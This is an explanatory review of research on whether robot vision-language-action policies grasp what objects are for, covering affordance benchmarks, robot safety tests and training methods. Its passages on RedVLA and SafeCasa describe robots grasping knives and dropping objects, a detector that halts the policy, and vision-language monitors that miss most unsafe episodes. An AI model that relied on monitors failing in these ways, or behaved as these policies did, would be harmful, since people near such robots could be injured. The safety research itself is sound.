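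The researchers then made the model compare the objects most likely to be confused before choosing. Over 12 tasks, the average success rate rose from 81.2% to 85.5%. In the task they had examined by hand, it rose from 84.1% to 92.2%. If 60% of the original failures there came from recognition, they accounted for about 9.5 percentage points:

0.60 × (100 − 84.1) ≈ 9.5

The gain of 8.1 points is nearly as large, which supports the claim that recognition was the main problem.

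These errors fit the first premise less well than they seem to. The system had to find the best-matching picture, so it was right to compare appearances but didn't compare them closely enough. A person can pick up the wrong one of two similar keys and still understand what keys are for. With the wax mug, comparing shape and colour more closely could make a wrong choice more likely, because the candle looks more like a typical mug than the can does. The misleading items in A4Bench come closer to the wax mug problem, but they test answers, not movements.

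Models newer than GPT-4o may also confuse fewer of these objects.

### Requests that name a use

"Bring me the mug" names an object, while "bring me something to drink from" names a use and leaves the choice of object to the robot. To answer the second request with the can, the robot has to:

1. work out that the person needs something that holds liquid and that a human mouth can drink from;
2. decide which of the objects in view would do;
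3. rule out any that are unsuitable at the moment, such as a dirty mug;
4. pick up one of the others.

A robot can often satisfy the first request by matching a word to a typical shape. The second request depends on a functional category, so grouping objects by appearance should cause the most problems there.

Some parts of the system don't need the category. If a vision-language model plans the task, it can turn the request into "pick up the can", which gives the policy an ordinary name for the object. The policy may still go to where the can stood in training.

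Among the robustness tests, LIBERO-Plus comes closest to testing requests that identify an object by its use. Some of its reworded instructions replace keywords with a commonsense description, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the policy understood the descriptions, because it also completed many of the tasks with no instruction at all. Fang and colleagues' test of π₀ with commonsense instructions was more informative, because misleading objects more than halved how often the arm approached the right one. However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of appearance, because an orange and a carton of orange juice share a word as well as an association.

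A cleaner test could use a can, a mug-shaped candle and a brick in three fixed places. There are six ways to arrange them and three requests, which makes 18 trials. The patterns of correct choices would be quite different:

| What the robot does | Something to drink from | Something that gives light | Something to build with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to one fixed place | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
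| Always takes the candle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Goes by looks | 0 of 6 | uncertain | 6 of 6 |
| Goes by function | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The score for light is uncertain for the robot that chooses by appearance, because nothing on the table looks like an ordinary lamp or candle. An experimenter would need to use many sets of objects and also ask for each object by name to check that the robot could recognise and reach it.

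### A knife on the cheese

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the physical safety of six policies in simulated kitchens that contained a hazard, such as a knife, a fragile bottle or a lit stove. The targeted unsafe event occurred in 64.9% of trials with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π₀.₅. The researchers chose the scenes to expose unsafe behaviour, so these rates don't estimate how often it would happen in an ordinary kitchen.

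Some of the outcomes were:

- Asked to put cream cheese in a basket, a robot lifted the knife that lay on the cheese and put the knife in the basket.
- Asked to put a bowl on the stove, a robot picked up a knife from the rim of the bowl and carried it for the rest of the task.
- Asked to move a bowl to a plate, a robot knocked over a wine bottle on the way.
- After turning on a stove, a robot put a book on the burner instead of a coffee pot.

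The knife result also occurred on real robot arms running π₀ and π₀.₅. When told to put a cup or a pear on a bowl, the robot grasped a knife lying on the object it was supposed to fetch. Unsafe events like this, or collisions with cups in the way, occurred in more than 80% of trials.

Zhang and colleagues describe the robot in the cheese example as "misidentifying" the knife as its target. If they are right, this is an odd case of grouping by appearance, because a knife looks nothing like a packet of cheese or a bowl. A simpler explanation is that the arm went to its target and the gripper closed on the knife because it was lying on top. In the researchers' comparisons, the added object's position mattered more than its orientation.

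Tests with altered instructions are also evidence against misidentification. In one set of tests, unsafe events occurred in 93.2% of trials with the normal instruction and 81.9% with an empty one. An empty instruction names no target, so the robot can't mistake a knife for a named target. The figures combine all the hazards, not just knives, but they suggest that most of the unsafe behaviour didn't depend on misunderstanding a name.

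The attention maps give mixed evidence about whether the policy overlooked objects. In several trials with a knife, the policy's attention covered the knife almost throughout, so the policy had probably not overlooked it. In trials where the arm hit a wine bottle, attention hardly touched the bottle, which is consistent with a failure to notice an obstacle. In one stove task, however, attention covered the bottle almost throughout. The researchers warn that these maps are not causal evidence, and the policy may have attended to a knife on top of a bowl only because the gripper was going there.

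The more capable policies tended to have more unsafe events. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following increases the risk. A policy that handles objects badly may also fail before it reaches the hazard. In 63.6% of π₀.₅'s trials, the robot completed the task and did something unsafe along the way.

A better functional concept might still have prevented some of these events. Someone who reaches for cheese and finds a knife on it will usually move the knife first, holding it by the handle. The policies showed no sign of doing this. Even if the gripper closed on the knife because it was nearby, the robot may have lacked any information that would have made it stop, or it may have encoded that information without using it, as other policies do with information about objects.

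The researchers reduced the danger by training a small detector to monitor π₀'s internal activity and halt the robot when the activity resembled that of earlier unsafe trials. Unsafe events fell from 90.9% to 31.4% of trials on familiar tasks, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. This shows that π₀'s internal activity is recognisably different in unsafe trials, but it doesn't show that π₀ represents what a knife is for.

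### Unsafe ways to complete a task

Unsafe behaviour also occurs when nobody has added a hazard. For *SafeCasa*, a study from November 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran GR00T N1.5 on six simulated kitchen tasks, such as moving an object from a cabinet to a counter. Two people watched the videos and labelled each episode as safe or unsafe:

| Outcome | Safe | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
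| Task completed | 358 | 41 | 10.3% |
| Task failed | 79 | 42 | 34.7% |

About one in ten completed tasks was unsafe. For example, an object could slip from the gripper and happen to land in the right place, which the simulator would count as a success.

The causes listed for the 83 unsafe episodes were:

- an unstable grasp, in 34 episodes;
- a collision with an obstacle, in 28;
- a collision between the gripper and the target, in 16;
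- letting go too early, in 5.

Most of these look like poor control, and some of the collisions may have happened because the policy missed an obstacle. The annotators had only these four labels for unsafe episodes, and none covers misunderstanding what an object is for, so such errors may have gone unrecorded. Kim and colleagues also excluded 80 of the original 600 episodes, including unclear cases and some that didn't fit the labels. In one, the robot released an object onto a stove's burner grate instead of a plate. The robot may have aimed badly or failed to distinguish the two surfaces, and the description isn't detailed enough to tell which.

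Vision-language models had trouble identifying the unsafe episodes. In a test with 166 safe episodes and 83 unsafe ones, Qwen3-VL-8B labeled every episode safe, which gave it an accuracy of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini reached 72.7%, and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 74.7% after fine-tuning on SafeCasa's examples. A robot's maker therefore can't assume that a general-purpose model monitoring the cameras will detect a dropped bowl.

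### Judging hazards without moving

Google DeepMind has built benchmarks for "semantic safety", which depends more directly on what objects are and do. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* for the many commonsense rules about everyday situations. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, or tip over a full wine glass. These hazards depend on what things are made of or contain and on who is nearby, so appearance alone is often a poor guide.

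Their first benchmark, ASIMOV, tests whether a model can recognise an undesirable instruction in a situation that is described or shown to it. The right answer can change with the setting. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be sensible for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing a dining table. The researchers gave models a "constitution", a list of rules for good behaviour written in plain language. With the best constitution, the model's answers matched people's 84.3% of the time.

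*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version, which draws on hospital injury reports and robot safety standards. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 read about a situation and chose the most likely injury from four options, their average accuracy was 92.3%. They did worse at judging actions, with best scores of 74% on how an action would change the risk and 66% on how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. Recognising risks in video was also harder, with drops of 27% for Claude and 40% for GPT-5.

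Another part of the benchmark tests affordances for a particular robot body. The model receives a picture and a limit, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and has to point to objects the robot can safely handle. Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp and couldn't lift anything whose off-centre weight would make it swing round. All three leading models chose an unsafe place to grip.

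The scoring is strict: one point on an unsuitable object counts as a violation even if the model's other points are correct. The pictures also don't show weight directly, so some errors may come from bad guesses about it. But the models often failed to recognise that an object was too heavy, which a person who knew the robot's limits would often notice. The high violation rates are better evidence that the models have trouble judging what a particular robot can do with an object than that they group objects by appearance.

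Developers now use these benchmarks to assess their robot models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about hazards before acting to separate collision-avoidance systems. IT Brief UK reports that Google DeepMind called Gemini Robotics ER 2 its safest robotics model so far on the second ASIMOV benchmark. But a good score for recognising hazards doesn't show that a robot will avoid them, because a planning model may identify a knife as dangerous while the policy that carries out its plan still closes the gripper on the blade.

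### Can anyone trace an accident to a category?

None of the failures described here can be traced to a category error. They all took place in simulations or controlled tests. Some have fairly clear causes of another kind, such as memorized positions, and the causes of the others are still uncertain. Accident records may not help much yet. Jindal and colleagues say that data on accidents caused by physical AI is scarce, and argue that waiting for more would result in huge harm to people.

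Even a detailed accident report might not identify the cause. If a household robot put a metal fork in a microwave, an investigator would need the instruction, the camera images and the robot's internal record of the objects it detected. The investigator could then repeat the task with the fork in another place, with a plastic fork, and with an unrelated object where the fork had been. If the robot always left out forks that were obviously metal but put in a metal one that looked like plastic, a category error would be a good explanation.

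The causal argument is therefore a reasonable prediction with little direct support so far. Its fourth premise is weak for many of the policies tested, because a remembered place or a familiar scene often determined where the arm went. This could change as policies improve. RageVLA finds objects wherever they are, but it can list them only under the classes it learned in training. If it saw a mug-shaped candle, it would probably list a mug, and the arm might then fetch the candle from anywhere on the table.

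## Training robots to represent function

Suppose a robot keeps bringing the mug-shaped candle to people who want a drink, and its developers try to correct this by training. The kind of training that works is evidence about the cause. If new labels are enough, the robot probably lacked information. If rearranging the model's embeddings is enough, the model had the information but organized it poorly. If the model could already tell the candle from the can, and the arm improves only when training ties that knowledge to movement, the robot lacked a link between the two.

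Most methods change more than one of these at once, so the most useful results come from ablations, in which researchers remove or alter one part of a system and test it again. It also matters whether the training generalizes to new objects. A robot trained on mugs, cans and jars may have learned only three labels, but if it also treats a gravy boat as something to drink from, without being given another label, it has a reusable concept.

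### An axis for each affordance

Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, try to organize embeddings by affordance. Their system, A4D, builds on CLIP's shared space for pictures and texts. It judges whether an object is movable in four steps:

1. It takes the embeddings of two texts, one for "movable" and one for its opposite. The line between them is the axis.
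2. Training on labelled photographs pulls each image towards the correct end of the axis and away from the other.
3. For a new photograph, A4D projects the image's embedding onto the axis, which means finding the nearest point on the line.
4. If that point lies past the midpoint, on the "movable" side, the answer is yes.

The position along the axis is

position = (image − not movable) · (movable − not movable) / |movable − not movable|²

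which is 0 at "not movable" and 1 at "movable".

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Put "not movable" at (1, 1) and "movable" at (5, 3). The axis is then (4, 2), and its squared length is 4² + 2² = 20. These are the positions of three invented photographs:

| Photograph | Embedding | Minus "not movable" | Position on the axis | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
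| Kitchen cart | (4, 4) | (3, 3) | (3×4 + 3×2) / 20 = 0.9 | movable |
| Counter bolted to the floor | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (1×4 + 2×2) / 20 = 0.4 | not movable |
| Cardboard box | (2, 8) | (1, 7) | (1×4 + 7×2) / 20 = 0.9 | movable |

The cart is 2.2 units from the counter and 4.5 from the box, so a system that grouped objects by overall closeness would put the cart with the counter. The projection uses only position along the axis, so it puts the cart with the box.

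The next table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers. "New" means absent from A4D's training.

| Objects | Affordances | Untrained CLIP | GPT-5.4 | A4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 48.1% | 78.9% | 94.2% |
| New | Familiar | 59.4% | 79.4% | 86.3% |
| Familiar | New | 30.8% | 85.4% | 60.8% |
| New | New | 40.0% | 82.5% | 60.5% |

Untrained CLIP scored near or below chance (50%) in most conditions. One version of A4D left CLIP's image embeddings unchanged and trained only the text side, which moves the ends of the axis. It scored 96.2% on familiar objects and 84.4% on new ones. For these affordances, the image embeddings must therefore have contained most of the information A4D needed. The untrained text embeddings set the axis in the wrong direction, which explains CLIP's failure better than missing information does.

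The scores on new affordances are harder to interpret. ViLT, an older model, got only 18.2% right on questions that paired familiar objects with new affordances. Reversing all its answers would give a score of 81.8%, so most of the questions probably had the same correct answer. If so, a program that always gave that answer would do nearly as well as GPT-5.4 and much better than A4D.

A4D can learn a new affordance from a few labelled examples. When Siva and colleagues held back one affordance and then added it with 16 examples, accuracy on it rose from about 70% to over 92%. But larger updates reduced accuracy on the original affordances, which fell from 98.5% to 57.9% after three rounds of adding new ones with all the available examples.

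Each axis is a reusable concept in a limited sense, because it extends to kinds of object that were not in the training data. The system as a whole is closer to a list of separate concepts, since learning "movable" and "stackable" doesn't teach it "traversable", which needs its own labels.

### Who supplied the labels

A score of 94.2% would be evidence of concept alignment only if the correct answers came from people. Siva and colleagues don't state who labelled the main test. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the labels on 15% to 21% of the questions, so the labels were evidently not just its own answers. A vision-language model supplies the labels for affordances that A4D adds during use, and it is instructed to judge for a robot, "not for a human".

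That instruction makes sense for planning a robot's own movements, but a person might rightly disagree with a label that is correct under it. The study didn't compare A4D's groups with groups made by people, so it didn't test whether they match human categories.

The results also do not include a separate score for conflict items. One of A4D's eight original affordances is "containable", so the wax mug and the empty can would be easy to add.

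### The same use with a different tool

A mug and a teapot both pour, but the teapot has a long spout and a handle on top. A robot that has watched someone pour from a mug has to work out which part of the teapot corresponds to the rim. Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *FUNCTO*, do this with a single video of a person using a tool:

1. The system marks three points on the tool in the video: where the person holds it, where it acts on the target, and its centre.
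2. A vision-language model receives the marked picture and proposes matching regions on the new tool. A second model picks the exact points.
3. The system turns the new tool until its three points line up with those in the video, and the vision-language model adjusts the tilt, because a teapot and a mug pour at different angles.
4. A planning program works out a path for the arm that follows the path of the tool in the video.

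In tests of pouring, cutting, scooping, brushing and pounding on a real robot, FUNCTO succeeded in 79.5% of trials with unseen tools, using a single video. DINOBot, which matches tools by visual features, succeeded in 57.5% using the same video. The best of three policies trained on 50 demonstrations per function succeeded in 32.5%.

FUNCTO used only one video, compared with 50 demonstrations for the other policies, but it also drew on a vision-language model's general knowledge of tools, which those policies did not have. Half of the unseen tools were the same kind as the one in the video, such as a smaller hammer, so only the other half tested transfer between different kinds of tool.

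Most failures came from the tool slipping in the gripper or hitting the target on the way. This suggests that the main difficulty was movement rather than finding the right part, and that FUNCTO had the information it needed and organized it well enough.

### Predicting how the working part moves

A shoe can drive in a nail, but not if it is swung exactly like a hammer. *FuncBridge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to predict paths as well as points. One part of the system learns from videos, without recorded robot commands, how seven points will move: the point on the tool that should do the work, the point it should reach, and five others on the tool. A second part learns from robot demonstrations how to turn those paths into movements.

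The demonstrations used a hammer, a T-shaped object, a pickaxe and a mustard bottle. The simulated tests used a scoop, a shoe and a book:

| Function | Best other method | FuncBridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting | 17% | 36% |
| Sweeping | 30% | 45% |
| Hooking | 14% | 23% |

These tools were "unseen" only in that the robot demonstrations left them out; the videos used to train the first part may have included them. The researchers also specified by hand which point on the tool should perform the action. When GPT-6-Astra chose the point instead, the success rate for hitting fell from 36% to 31%, because it sometimes picked an unsuitable point, such as the top side of a book.

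Zhou and colleagues also came close to measuring what was missing. They trained the second part of the system several times, each time with a different kind of correct information about how to hit with each tool, including the unseen tools.

| Information supplied | Success at hitting with unseen tools |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| A picture that marks where to hold the tool and where to strike with it | 20% |
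| A video of a person using the tool | 19% |
| Every frame of a successful run | 23% |
| The same frames with the background removed | 32% |
| The true paths of the points | 49% |

Marking the right part of the tool raised the success rate by 11 percentage points, and giving the policy the true paths raised it by 40. So knowing which part of a shoe can strike a nail was only a small part of what success required. Even with the true paths, the policy failed about half the time, which must be mostly because it carried out the movement badly. Success fell from 49% with true paths to 36% with predicted ones, which suggests that the predictions were also often wrong.

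FUNCTO and FuncBridge both reuse a pattern of bringing a particular part of the tool to a particular part of the target. The pattern carries over from a hammer to a shoe, so it is more than a list of labels. But both methods start after someone has judged the tool suitable, and that judgment is what the substitution studies tested without extra training. If someone asked FUNCTO to pour from the wax mug, it would presumably find the rim and tip the mug over the bowl, even though the mug is a candle.

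### Adding affordance targets to robot training

Several groups have added affordances to the training of vision-language-action models. *AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) extends π₀ with a module that guides the robot's movement by predicting what the target object looks like, where to touch it, and its 3D shape and position. The module first learns from 8.8 million examples, mostly pictures with marked objects or points. The whole policy then trains on simulated robot data, with affordance labels produced by other AI models, and finally on the test tasks.

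The ablations used LIBERO and CALVIN, another set of simulated tasks. The CALVIN score is the average number of tasks the robot completed out of five in a row, in a setting it had not been trained in.

| Version | LIBERO | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
| Original π₀ | 94.4% | 3.84 |
| Extra robot data, no affordance training | 92.4% | 3.93 |
| Affordance module, frozen after the first stage | 67.1% | 2.83 |
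| Full data and targets, but the three predictions kept apart | 90.3% | 3.89 |
| Full system | 95.8% | 4.33 |

The extra robot data did little on its own. Adding the affordance training raised the LIBERO score from 92.4% to 95.8% and the CALVIN score from 3.93 to 4.33. This is the best estimate of the training's benefit, but some of the gain may come from the 8.8 million examples and the extra module that the full system also had.

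The version with separate predictions used the same data and targets as the full system, and differed only in that its three predictions could not draw on one another. It did no better than the version with no affordance training. The improvement therefore depended on how the model combined the labels, not on the labels alone.

Freezing the module made the policy much worse than the original π₀. Either the module's predictions were poor on robot images, or the rest of the policy couldn't use them unless the two were trained together. Either way, what the module had learned about affordances from pictures did not transfer to movement without further training.

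The researchers also tested the policies on a real arm, in scenes where only the instruction determined the correct action. With the same drawer in front of it, the robot was told either to pick something up or to close the drawer. π₀ succeeded in 46.7% of the pick-up trials and 40.0% of the drawer-closing trials, while AffordanceVLA succeeded in 86.7% and 100%. With a toaster, π₀ often closed its gripper when it should have pressed the button. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that affordance targets keep the model closer to its original understanding of language while it learns to move. The drawer results are consistent with this, but each figure comes from 15 trials and the two policies had different earlier training.

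The "affordance" targets in this work specify only which object to handle, where to touch it and what shape it is. These could be nearly the same for the ceramic mug and the candle, since both have a handle in the same place. A policy could therefore learn the targets perfectly and still bring the candle instead of the mug.

### Supplying the information in a different form

*AffordVLA* (Kong, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a "teacher" to train a robot policy. Given an instruction to hammer in a nail, a vision-language model names the relevant part, such as the hammer's handle, and a second model locates it in the image. Training then makes the policy's internal image features more similar to the teacher's. The researchers remove the teacher after training, and the policy runs on its own.

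On five simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, AffordVLA succeeded in 61.2% of trials in tidy scenes like those in its training and 28.8% in cluttered ones, compared with 31.6% and 6.6% for π₀. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching with the teacher, because AffordVLA also takes part of its design from the newer π₀.₅. A more controlled comparison removed only the matching. Without it, success fell on several tasks, and the policy needed about 5,200 more training steps to reach an average success rate of 45%.

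The researchers also gave π₀.₅ the teacher's knowledge directly, as an extra image with the useful part marked. On most of eight real-world tasks, such as hanging up a mug and cutting a banana, this version did worse than π₀.₅ without the marks. Kong and colleagues think the extra image disrupted the kind of input the model was trained on. Delay may also have contributed, since producing the marks increased the time per decision from 80 to 207 milliseconds.

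The same information helped when training built it into the policy's features but mostly hurt when it was given as an extra input. This is good evidence that π₀.₅ needed more than the location of the handle. It is weaker evidence of a functional concept, because the teacher marks a part that suits the instruction and is not designed to judge whether the object can do the job.

### Writing movements as words

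Another approach is to protect what the vision-language model already knows. Continued training on pictures and text may help with this, but it is expensive. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, avoid it by making the robot data look like ordinary text. Their system, VLM2VLA, writes three things in turn:

1. the next part of the task, such as moving to the carrot;
2. a rough direction, such as down and slightly forward;
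3. the distances to move, as ordinary numbers.

This resembles what the model learned from the web, so small changes are enough to teach it. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google vision-language model, by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The fine-tuned model kept more than 85% of Gemma's performance on visual question-answering tests.

A control version of VLM2VLA had the same training data and method but wrote each digit as a rare symbol with no previous connection to numbers. It answered the picture questions about as well as VLM2VLA. But when the robot had to pick up whatever lay above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, who was not in the robot data, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of trials and the control in 30%.

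The version that wrote its movements in familiar words succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, and the other succeeded in nine of 30. With so few trials, the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, this is the most direct evidence among these methods that the missing part can be the link between general knowledge and movement, because both versions had kept that knowledge but the first used it better.

VLM2VLA gives the robot access to whatever concepts Gemma already has, without adding a functional concept or a list of labels. If Gemma can tell that a wax mug is solid, the robot might act on that, but Hancock and colleagues didn't test whether the robot knows what objects are for. To test this, an experimenter could keep their setup and ask the robot for the object that would hold coffee.

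The method also has practical limits. Writing out one round of movements took a median of 6.1 seconds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to check after each round whether to repeat the step. The robot could move its gripper in any direction but not turn it, so even if it picked up the can, it could not pour from it.

### Putting the old knowledge back

Developers can also try to restore knowledge after robot training. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, merged two robot policies with PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which both were made. Their method works on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

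1. For each layer, subtract PaliGemma's weights from the policy's. The difference is everything that robot training changed.
2. Split the difference into many separate components.
3. Give each component a coefficient α between 0 and 1. Zero undoes that part of the robot training, and one keeps it.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the merged model both describes pictures like PaliGemma and moves like the policy.

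In symbols, with Cₖ for the components,

merged weights = PaliGemma's weights + α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ + …

The table gives accuracy on VQAv2, a test with questions about photographs, and average success on three sets of LIBERO tasks.

| Model | Questions about photographs | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 0% |
| π₀.₅ | 8.2% | 91.3% |
| π₀.₅, merged | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| π₀.₅, merged with one coefficient per layer | 38.2% | 4.3% |
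| π₀-FAST | 9.9% | 80.0% |
| π₀-FAST, merged | 28.9% | 71.4% |

For π₀.₅, the merger restored most of the lost ability to answer questions and barely reduced LIBERO success. π₀-FAST recovered less of this ability, and its LIBERO success fell more. Using a single coefficient for each layer left π₀.₅ almost unable to complete the tasks, so the changes that support movement and those that damage language must be mixed within layers.

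Aissi and colleagues also tried keeping only the largest components of the weight changes from robot training. With 16 components per layer, the model described pictures about as well as it ever would, but the robot never succeeded. It needed at least 1,024 per layer to pass a 90% success rate. A policy apparently stores what it learns about movement in many small changes to the weights.

The method puts back PaliGemma's own weights, so it would work even if robot training had erased everything. Its success therefore doesn't show that π₀.₅ kept its knowledge. The method also adds no information about function, so the merged model can contain only as much information about cans and candles as PaliGemma did.

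π₀.₅ completes most LIBERO tasks even when the instruction contains the wrong nouns, so doing well there doesn't require much knowledge of objects. The unchanged LIBERO score therefore doesn't show that the restored knowledge guides the arm either. The researchers did not test the merged models on real robots or on tasks unlike those in the training data.

Running the cube test on π₀.₅ before and after merging, with photographs of an empty can and a wax mug, would be more informative. If the merged model named the can in words but still placed the cube at random, merging would have restored the knowledge without connecting it to the arm's movements.
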